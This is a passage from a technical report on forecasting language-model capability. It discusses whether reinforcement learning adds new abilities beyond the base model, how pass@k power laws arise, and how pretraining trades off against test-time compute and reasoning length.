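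The largest pretraining run in the chess experiment used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one nine-thousandth of what Chinchilla used in 2022. Chess also allows exact checking, uses a tiny vocabulary and requires no knowledge of the world to play well. Shen and colleagues warn against reading their constants as predictions for language models. The experiments with larger models concentrate on mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so they provide little evidence about work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

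A bigger problem for forecasters is that each experiment holds fixed the things that differ between companies. All the chess models learned from the same collection of games and went through the same SFT and RL method. Under those conditions, a lower loss nearly always means a better model. Losses from different companies are also measured differently, because loss per token depends on which text a developer holds out and how it splits text into tokens, with longer tokens being harder to predict.

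RL can lead to different levels of performance in different model families, even when the base models are almost the same size. When Tan and colleagues repeated their experiment on Meta's Llama 3 models, the same formula fitted, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model peaked at about 50 percent on the held-out problems, compared with about 59 percent for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) likewise found that how RL scales depends not only on total compute but also on how well the base model matches the problems it trains on.

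Differences in RL methods add to this. A company might never publish a detail like the change in arithmetic that raised Khatri and colleagues' ceiling by nine points. A forecaster who fits one curve through models from several developers should therefore expect much more scatter than the one or two percentage points in the chess experiment, even with accurate figures for each model's loss and RL compute.

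## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

In the chess experiments, RL sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that the model had almost never chosen before. Whether this counts as a new ability matters to forecasters because it determines what limits the gain from RL. If RL only makes a model's existing good answers more common, it cannot raise pass@1 above the share of problems that the base model could already solve given many attempts. Pretraining would still set the limit, and forecasters could estimate it before RL began. If RL also creates skills, developers could keep raising capability past that limit without changing the base model or its loss.

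### Base models with hundreds of attempts

The view that RL adds no new abilities rests mainly on *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RL, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they started from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and used six tests ranging from school word problems to the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. They also tested programming and problems with diagrams, starting from models that already had some fine-tuning.

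The RL-trained models led at one attempt per problem, but this lead disappeared within tens or hundreds of attempts, and the base models then usually moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts per problem. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

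Longer training made the trade-off sharper. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on 821 competition problems that it did not train on:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Even on the 2,000 training problems, pass@256 slipped from 67.2 to 64.3 percent while pass@1 rose from 9.9 to 42.5 percent.

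The evidence that base models match RL-trained models when given many attempts is stronger than the evidence that they outperform them. When Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms on the same competition problems, pass@256 was between 67.0 and 69.7 percent, close to the base model's 69.1. On MATH500, an easier test, all six scored slightly above the base model. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives more support to the idea that RL loses some of the base model's abilities. Across the models it examined, more questions lost a verified solution after RL than gained one.

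Yue and colleagues also checked whether RL had produced new kinds of solution. The base model gave the RL-trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical ones, though this check covered only two AIME problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate R1 kept scoring well above its base model as k grew. So the comparison can reveal abilities that a model has acquired from a stronger teacher.

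Even if pretraining limits what RL can achieve, these models were far below that limit. After 450 steps, RL had closed less than a third of the gap between the base model's pass@1 and its pass@256. A developer could in principle gain much more from RL without improving pretraining.

### Why predicting text produces coverage

A base model never trains to solve problems in many attempts, so its success at large k needs explaining. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a mathematical account. They measure coverage by how often the model badly underrates an answer from the training data:

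Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

Here x is a prompt and y is a complete answer drawn from the data. π(y|x) is the probability of that answer in the data, and π̂(y|x) is its probability under the model. Cov_N is the share of answers that are at least N times less likely under the model than in the data, and lower values are better. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for finding a good answer among roughly N attempts, provided the data contains good answers often enough.

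Loss depends on the same ratio, but it averages the ratio's logarithm over all answers, so two models with the same loss can have very different coverage. Suppose every question has one right answer, which the data always gives. Model A gives that answer a probability of 0.1 on every question. Model B gives it a probability of 1 on three-quarters of the questions and 0.0001 on the rest. Both have an average loss of 2.3 nats per answer. With one attempt per question, A solves 10 percent of the questions and B solves 75 percent. With a hundred attempts, A solves nearly all of them and B still solves about 75 percent. RL could also improve A on more questions, because A earns some reward on every question.

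Low loss does guarantee some coverage. If D is the model's average excess loss over a whole answer, then

Cov_N ≤ D / (ln N − 1)

However, D usually grows with the length of the answer. With an excess of 0.1 nats per token, D is 100 for a 1,000-token answer. Guaranteeing a Cov_N below 10 percent would then take about e^1001 attempts, whereas real base models solve long problems in hundreds of attempts.

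Chen and colleagues' main theorem gives a much better guarantee that does not depend explicitly on answer length. It has the form F/ln N + G, where F and G depend on how flexible the model is and shrink as the number of training examples grows. The proof uses the fact that, under logarithmic loss, each training answer whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of N adds at least ln N nats to its loss compared with the true distribution. A model that underestimates many answers this badly therefore cannot be the one that fits the data best. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, excess loss grew in proportion to answer length while coverage hardly changed. In one run, coverage got worse while the loss was still improving.

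Forecasters can't simply replace loss with Cov_N, because calculating Cov_N requires the true probability of each answer in the data. The main theorem also assumes that the model can represent the data exactly. The link from coverage to success is firmer for repeated sampling than for RL.

### Building skills from other skills

The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from invented tasks, where researchers know what the model learned before RL. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by deleting repeated letters. Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so the model could not guess what it did. They then trained the model with RL on problems that used two functions in succession, and tested it on combinations of functions that it had not combined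 during RL.

RL on problems with at most two functions raised the model's accuracy from 5 to about 30 percent on problems with three functions and from 1 to 15 percent on problems with four. RL on single functions left accuracy near zero on these harder problems. Rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own correct attempts, also left accuracy near zero. It used the same two-function problems for training but never exceeded 2.6 percent on problems with three functions.

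On hard problems with five functions, the RL-trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had also found. Yuan and colleagues therefore argue that benchmarks of mixed difficulty can hide a new skill, because the base model may already solve most of the problems in a few attempts.

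The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17 to 35 percent without any RL on Countdown. The skill carried over only if the model had already learned the basics of the game.

Other experiments are less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately through RL usually failed when a problem needed both. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding about single functions. *Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts more directly with their results. It found that RL on chains of three to five arithmetic problems helped only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, even though the model could already do each part.

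The difference may come from what the model could do before RL. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so RL had successes to reinforce. A model that has never chained two parts may almost never complete a chain of three. In *Composition-RL* (2026), RL on two-part problems made from existing questions raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three-part problems to 74 percent, versus 46 percent after RL on ordinary questions. This extends the benefit beyond string puzzles, but average accuracy doesn't show whether the starting model could have found the same answers given many attempts.

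### Success after long failure

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can work when the starting model never succeeds. They adapted a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. The starting model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test problems, with 128 attempts at each.

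Ordinary RL made no progress because the algorithm learns from differences in reward among attempts at the same problem, and there are none when every attempt fails. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1 percent of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent. A forecaster extrapolating from the first few hundred steps would have predicted almost no progress.

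The test does not prove that the model could never produce these solutions before RL. It used 12,800 attempts, whereas RL with the default settings made 768 attempts per step, or about 346,000 over the long plateau. A solution with a one in 50,000 chance per attempt would probably not appear in the test but would appear several times in training. Even so, an ability that rare would have been useless to users, and RL made it reliable.

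Training for longer may also matter on less artificial tasks. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project with unusually long RL training, as evidence that RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve on tasks where the base model does poorly, such as puzzles made of letters in a grid. They caution that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which make it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that RL first concentrates probability on answers that already work, which can narrow coverage, and begins to widen it only after prolonged training. If so, Yue and colleagues' runs may have ended during the narrowing phase, but coverage was still falling at 450 steps, so their data contain no evidence of a recovery.

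### Room to improve and problems within reach

Some of the disagreement disappears once researchers control the base model's training data. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025), Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied RL to problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if the intermediate steps were also right, to exclude lucky answers.

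On problems with up to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose consistently, by up to 42 points, when the RL training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally but not reliably. The benefit disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard. On this account, Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because they used standard mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining already covers well.

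Pretraining still limited what RL could do. Zhang and colleagues tested models on problems that put the same arithmetic in a different story context. RL failed to transfer the skill if that context had made up 0.1 percent or less of the pretraining data. At 1 percent, RL could extend the skill to problems with 20 operations, even when the pretraining examples in that context had only two. Whether RL worked therefore depended on a difference in the pretraining mixture that might barely affect the average loss.

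In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found that the order of pretraining examples matters as well as their number. Their model learned rules for rewriting strings of symbols, such as one that shortens "dff" to "b". In RL it had to reduce a long string to a single symbol while writing no more than 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after RL it could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge several rules into one step. A model that had seen shortening steps about as often in pretraining, but with fewer of them in a row, developed far fewer merged steps.

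Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model simplifying logic circuits. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four levels of increasing difficulty within 16 attempts. Before RL, it had rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. In both experiments, though, the hard problems were hard because the ordinary solution would not fit within the length limit. A base model with a longer limit might have solved some of them step by step, so RL partly added a way to solve problems with less test-time compute.

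### How many attempts should count

Pass@k at large k can make a base model look better than it is. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64 percent chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for this problem, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 questions they checked. On the AIME, it had one for 5 of 6, excluding an ambiguous case. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, where a solution must pass every test, and the pass@k curves there looked similar to those for math.

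*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with an RL-trained version on five mathematics tests. It counts an attempt only if another model, with 8 billion parameters, judges the reasoning correct as well as the answer. Many of the base model's correct answers had come from flawed reasoning, while the RL-trained model's reasoning was usually sound. The result depends on how well the judge can detect errors, but it covers far more solutions than Yue and colleagues could read by hand.

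Even with better checking, researchers would still have to decide how large k should be. Language models normally give every possible string at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts any of them would eventually solve every problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that the measure then shows only the fraction of tasks with a non-zero chance of success. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32, partly because larger values make it harder to tell models apart.

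How many attempts a test should allow depends on the use, because extra attempts help only if something can pick out the correct answer. Forecasts of AI's economic effects mostly concern uses that need a good answer on the first attempt. For those uses, going from one success in a thousand attempts to one in two is a large gain in capability, even if RL has only made an answer the base model could already produce more likely.

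### Tasks with many turns

The distinction is especially blurred for agents, which act, see the result and act again. If a task has 30 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the whole task about once in a billion attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 90 percent, the model will complete about 4 percent of attempts. Before RL, the model could already do each step, but no realistic amount of sampling would have produced the full sequence.

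Experiments with agents have begun to test this. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds of searching, the model solved 77 of 100 such questions before RL and 81 afterwards. It gained five and lost one, which is weak evidence of improvement because a split at least as uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. RL differed more clearly from imitation. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions solved only 73. The RL-trained model solved nine questions that this copy missed, while the copy solved one that the RL-trained model missed.

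Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found larger gains. On four tasks, including programming and database queries, RL-trained agents stayed ahead of the models before RL as the number of attempts grew. Yet their individual actions were no better on average. When both models faced the same situation, the RL-trained one chose the better action in 47 percent of programming cases and 43 percent of cases in a game about crossing a grid. The RL-trained model was better at recovering from mistakes. After Zhu and colleagues inserted an error, it made the better choice about two-thirds of the time and finished 38.5 percent of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9 percent for the model before RL.

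Zhu and colleagues also measured the probability that the original model assigned to the RL-trained agent's behaviour on command-line tasks. It assigned single actions nearly as much probability as its own. But over a complete successful run, the RL-trained model assigned the recorded text about e^228 times as much probability as the original did. That figure exaggerates the gap in ability, because it counts every choice of wording and there are many other ways to succeed. Still, it shows that small changes at each turn can add up to behaviour that the original model would almost never produce.

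The advantage depended on how many turns the agents could take. It shrank when they had eight attempts per task and a tight limit on turns, and the original model did better on some tasks, since an agent good at recovering from mistakes needs enough turns to do so. A forecast that treats RL and test-time compute as separate additions to capability will therefore overestimate the value of RL when agents have few turns and underestimate it when they have many.

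## Experiments that trade pretraining against test-time compute

Extra turns and attempts use compute every time someone runs a model, and a developer could use that compute to pretrain a better model instead. Since 2024, several experiments have compared the two options directly. The easiest form of test-time compute to analyse is repeated sampling, in which a model makes many independent attempts at the same problem.

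### Why average success rates mislead

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, a hundred attempts succeed at least once 63 percent of the time.

A forecaster who can predict a model's average success rate (pass@1) from pretraining loss still can't calculate pass@100, because it also depends on how the success rate p varies across problems. Suppose that every problem in one benchmark has p = 0.01, while in another benchmark half the problems have p = 0.02 and the other half have p = 0. Pass@1 is 1 percent on both, but a hundred attempts per problem solve 63 percent of the first benchmark and only 43 percent of the second, where no number of attempts can solve more than half. Putting the average p into the formula overestimates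 pass@k whenever p varies, because each increase in p adds less to pass@k than the one before.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let models make up to 10,000 attempts per problem and found that averages over a whole benchmark often follow a power law:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a/k^b

When pass@k is close to 1, the left side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved. A power law is surprising here because the chance of failing any single problem falls exponentially, which is much faster. With p = 0.01, that chance drops from 37 percent after 100 attempts to 0.004 percent after 1,000.

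Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the power law to the spread of difficulty. Let f(p) be the density of problems with success rate p. The share unsolved after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k × f(p) over all values of p. When k is large, only problems with very small p contribute much, and for them (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). If f(p) behaves like C × p^(b − 1) near zero, the integral is approximately

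C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for a given b. Every problem yields exponentially fast, but as k grows, the ones that remain are harder and harder. With b = 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the unsolved share.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved, under mild assumptions, that a power law in k requires this pattern of very hard problems. They found the pattern in the success rates of Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 competition mathematics problems. One Llama 3 model was an exception in tests that tried to make models answer harmful requests. It answered every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of nearly impossible cases, and its curve rose faster than a power law.

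Forecasters can use this result by estimating the distribution of p from a moderate number of attempts and then calculating pass@k for larger k. In tests on artificial data, this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the average curve. However, ten thousand failed attempts aren't enough to distinguish a problem with p = 0 from one with p = 0.000001, and pass@k will level off below 100 percent on a benchmark with many problems where p = 0.

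### Matching larger models with extra attempts

Brown and colleagues measured how much repeated sampling improved the scores of models available in 2024. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27 percent of mathematics problems in one attempt and 57 percent within 10,000 attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9 percent of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite in one attempt and 56 percent within 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent in one attempt.

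They also compared Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters at equal test-time compute. The smaller model had higher coverage on two sets of mathematics word problems and on formal proofs. The larger model was almost always better on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. No Pythia model, up to 12 billion parameters, solved any of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because Pythia's training data contained little code.

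Within a model family, the coverage curves had similar shapes but were shifted horizontally when the number of attempts was plotted on a logarithmic scale. A better model therefore performed roughly like a weaker one from the same family given a fixed multiple of the attempts. Forecasters could use this multiple to convert between pretraining and sampling, but it varies with the task and the model family, and it is undefined for a model that never succeeds.

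In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) counted pretraining compute as well as test-time compute. They gave extra test-time compute to a version of Google's PaLM 2 and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. They had further trained the smaller model to revise its own answers, and they used a second model to score its solutions step by step.

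How much extra computing the smaller model can afford depends on how heavily people use it. A model with M times as many parameters, trained on the same data, costs M times as much to train and to run. If R is the ratio of tokens generated in use to tokens seen in pretraining, the smaller model can match the larger one's total compute by multiplying its own test-time compute by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

The factor of 3 is there because each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in generation. With M = 14, the smaller model can use about 258 times its normal test-time compute when R = 0.16, 63 times when R = 0.79, but only 16 times when R = 22. In heavy use, the pretraining compute saved by using the smaller model is spread over so many answers that it adds little to each one.

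Snell and colleagues sorted 500 mathematics problems into five levels by how often the smaller model solved them. On the easier levels, or when R was low, extra test-time compute generally worked better than using the larger model. On the hardest problems, no test-time method helped much, and more pretraining was more effective.

The experiment favored test-time compute in some respects. For the comparison with the larger model, Snell and colleagues used the correct answers to sort the problems by difficulty, and they left the 2,048 attempts per problem that sorting took out of the compute budget. The larger model also got no extra test-time compute. They enlarged the model without adding training data, which isn't the most efficient way to use pretraining compute.

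### Picking the right attempt

Coverage is useful only if there is a way to identify a correct attempt, and even software tests are not fully reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results. Most mathematics word problems and nearly all ordinary requests have no automatic check.

Brown and colleagues measured the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answer on mathematics problems, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, but the best result from majority voting or a model trained to score answers rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. Majority voting picks the most common answer, so it can't benefit from a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts.

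Emadi's *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) lists this among three recurring problems with such research: studies count a success before choosing an answer, use information a working system would not have, or leave out costs.

A model that reasons for longer ends with one answer, so there is no need to choose among several. But its later steps build on the earlier ones, so the formula for independent attempts doesn't apply, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Snell and colleagues found that a model revising its work in sequence turned about 38 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones, so they still had to choose among the versions. Revising still worked best on easy problems, where the first attempt was often nearly right. Harder problems benefited from a mix of revisions and fresh starts.

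### A scaling law for training and sampling together

The experiments above used models that already existed. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked which model a developer should train if the model will make many attempts at each problem. They used 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens of web text. Of these, 85 came from earlier research on the Chinchilla law. Roberts and colleagues trained the other 21 to cover overtrained models, which are trained on far more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

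Roberts and colleagues used eight tasks that were simple enough for such small models. Four were existing tests: LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and three sets of science questions. The other four each had 1,000 short, machine-written questions on facts, arithmetic, cause and effect, and the positions of objects. They measured the probability that a model gave to each correct answer, which serves as p in the formula for pass@k.

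They call the result a train-to-test law and fitted it in two forms. The first adds a term for attempts to the Chinchilla equation:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

Here L is the average of −log(pass@k) over the questions in a task, so the constants differ from those for ordinary text. The last term has the power-law form that Schaeffer and colleagues explained. When k = 1, that term is constant and the equation reduces to the Chinchilla law.

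The second form predicts pass@k itself. It assumes that success rates across questions follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with mean μ and a parameter ν that is larger when the rates are more alike. Both depend on the loss that the Chinchilla equation gives for N and D. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives

pass@k = 1 − Β(μν, (1 − μ)ν + k) / Β(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

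where Β is the Beta function, a standard function of two numbers. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 (μ = 0.5 and ν = 2), for instance, this becomes 1 − 1/(k + 1). By modelling the spread of difficulty, this form avoids the overestimate that comes from using the average success rate.

In both forms, the developer has one budget for training and another for use:

6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_test

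The second constraint is on the number of operations needed to generate one token in each of k attempts. A model half the size can make twice as many attempts, so adding parameters raises the score by improving each attempt but lowers it by reducing the number of attempts. Training on more tokens doesn't have this drawback, because it doesn't increase the compute needed to run the model.

Both forms of the law therefore favour models much smaller than the Chinchilla optimum, trained on far more tokens, with the second form recommending even smaller ones than the first. To check this, Roberts and colleagues compared real models with the same training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the same test-time budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token. These are the pass@k scores, with the number of parameters in brackets:

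| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.3% (901 million) |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| Science questions (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
| Simple facts | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
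| Simple arithmetic | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Cause and effect | 8.1% (37 million) | 1.4% (901 million) |
| Positions of objects | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |

The science scores are low because the models had to produce the answer without seeing any answer options. The overtrained model did best on all eight tasks. When Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to the 85 standard checkpoints alone, it predicted the overtrained ones well, with a relative error of 2.8 percent for the first form and 8.4 percent for the second.

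The budget gives a 37-million-parameter model about 27 attempts, a 455-million-parameter model about two and a 901-million-parameter model only one, so the table compares coverage at very different values of k. On LAMBADA, a user would have no way to tell which of 27 guesses at the last word was correct, and Emadi notes that Roberts and colleagues don't include the compute needed to choose one. The results apply most directly to work that can be checked easily and reliably, such as writing code against a good set of tests. Applying them to today's models also requires extrapolating a long way. The published forecasts go up to 10²⁵ FLOP of training, nearly 400,000 times the largest budget in the experiment.

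### A better score from a worse loss

These results show that a forecast based on loss can rank two models in the wrong order. With the training budget in the table, a 37-million-parameter model sees about 115 billion tokens and a 455-million-parameter model about 9.4 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give losses of about 3.10 nats per token for the smaller model and 2.82 for the larger, though these are rough estimates because the constants come from different text. The smaller model predicts text much worse, yet it has almost twice the coverage on LAMBADA when both models use the same test-time compute.

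Measuring the base model's loss directly doesn't solve the problem. The forecaster would find that the small model is worse at prediction than its training budget suggests and would lower the predicted score, even though the developer accepted a higher loss so that the model could make more attempts. The forecast also needs the number of attempts, k, as an input. In the first form of the law, lower loss still improves the score among models with the same k.

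Overtraining remained worthwhile after fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned the models on three sets of science questions, using both ordinary next-token prediction and SFT, which computes the loss only on the answers. After SFT, the best overtrained model scored 66.8 percent on SciQ, compared with 57.6 percent for the Chinchilla-optimal one. The best model was less overtrained than before fine-tuning, which agrees with earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

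Roberts and colleagues did not test RL, which could shift the optimum towards either larger or smaller models. RL often raises pass@1 but barely changes pass@k at large k. A model that usually succeeds on its first attempt gains less from extra attempts, which weakens the case for small models. Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models learn more efficiently from RL weakens it further. But in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, scores rose faster during RL when models had been pretrained on more tokens, which favours small models trained for longer.

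### What long answers cost

The constraint 2Nk suits short answers, but it flatters small models that write long chains of thought. Whenever a model generates a token, its attention mechanism consults the tokens that came before, and the hardware has to fetch stored data about each of them. The cost of an answer with T tokens is therefore closer to

2NT + cT²

where c depends on the model and the hardware. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, estimated that in answers longer than about 4,000 tokens, the second term is 10 to 1,000 times the first.

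Using a smaller model reduces this second term only a little. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the number of parameters increases the stored data per token by 18 percent. For 32,000 tokens, the 0.6-billion-parameter model stores 3.5 gigabytes, almost three times the size of the model itself.

When Sadhukhan and colleagues counted only arithmetic operations, sampling a small model many times was the most efficient way to reach high coverage on AIME problems. When they included memory access, a 14-billion-parameter model with fewer attempts was more efficient. Below that size, using a larger model was better than adding attempts or lengthening the reasoning. The threshold was 7 billion parameters for a family of models that had learned to reason by imitating R1. Designs that consult only part of the earlier text need considerably less memory access. These corrections weaken the case for very small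 models, but there is still a case for overtraining.

### Where longer reasoning stops helping

Longer reasoning can lower accuracy. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), researchers made a model keep thinking after it would normally have stopped. Its accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as the average chain of thought grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at about 16,000. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that accuracy starts to fall at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones.

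For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to provoke such failures. One prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds several irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning grew longer. With five irrelevant statements, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70 percent on its shortest responses to 30 percent on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and the models remained highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests.

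Some other evidence that longer chains of thought harm accuracy comes from a statistical effect. Researchers often plot accuracy among the chains still running at each length. If three of four chains have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the chains still running falls from 75 to 50 percent, although no answer has changed.

In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) separated this effect from real changes in the answers by interrupting chains every 512 tokens to record the answer the model would give at that point. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by about 8 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept going improved by 8.5 points, but the departure of correct chains lowered accuracy by 16.8. Across the six models they tested, the departure of finished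 chains caused every fall in accuracy among unfinished chains. However, the models were small, and in the one test that went up to 16,384 tokens, the improvement among chains that kept going was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The departure of finished chains also probably does not explain the decline in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, because the researchers extended the reasoning themselves.

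Zhou and colleagues also restarted the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 379 places where it already had the correct answer. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Even a perfect rule for when to stop, which would require knowing the right answers, would have raised overall accuracy by only about two percentage points.

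Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, report a much larger gain from perfect stopping, nearly 10 points on average, mostly in models that reason about images. Their method may explain part of the difference, because they checked for a correct answer after every line of reasoning, which gives a model many chances to be right once, much as pass@k does. They doubt that luck explains the result, because models lost correct answers more often on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, where guessing is easier.

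For many tasks, extra reasoning makes little difference. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which asks questions about office documents, GPT-5.5 scored between 59.1 and 59.8 percent at four depths of thinking. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested whether models could judge which of several choices would work out best in a long project. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting lowered accuracy by 0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and raised it by 2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. The changes were probably small because the deciding evidence appeared only later in the project. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found sharply diminishing returns in every model family with adjustable effort, though at high settings more effort still improved results in competition mathematics and hardly improved them on tests of knowledge.

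Giving agents more test-time compute has had mixed results. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that raising the reasoning effort of Kimi-K3, an open model, did not always raise its success rate. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), higher effort helped on average, but all eight models tested on command-line tasks failed some tasks that they had solved at the lowest setting. Some of these losses would occur by chance, since agents don't behave the same way every time. The limit on an agent's total compute seems to matter more. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising this limit lets agents solve harder tasks and changes how fast the best models appear to be improving. A forecaster who compares agents tested under different limits could therefore mistake the effect of a higher limit for an improvement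 in the model.

How much test-time compute a model can benefit from also depends on its pretraining. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, found that scores eventually levelled off as models used more tokens, and that models with more training compute reached higher scores. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) derives a similar dependence for a model simple enough to solve exactly. In that model, when there is too little pretraining, reasoning beyond a certain number of steps increases the error, and only better pretraining raises that number. If large language models behave the same way, a forecast that adds a fixed bonus for longer reasoning will overestimate weak base models and underestimate strong ones.

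## What developers' published curves imply about rates of exchange

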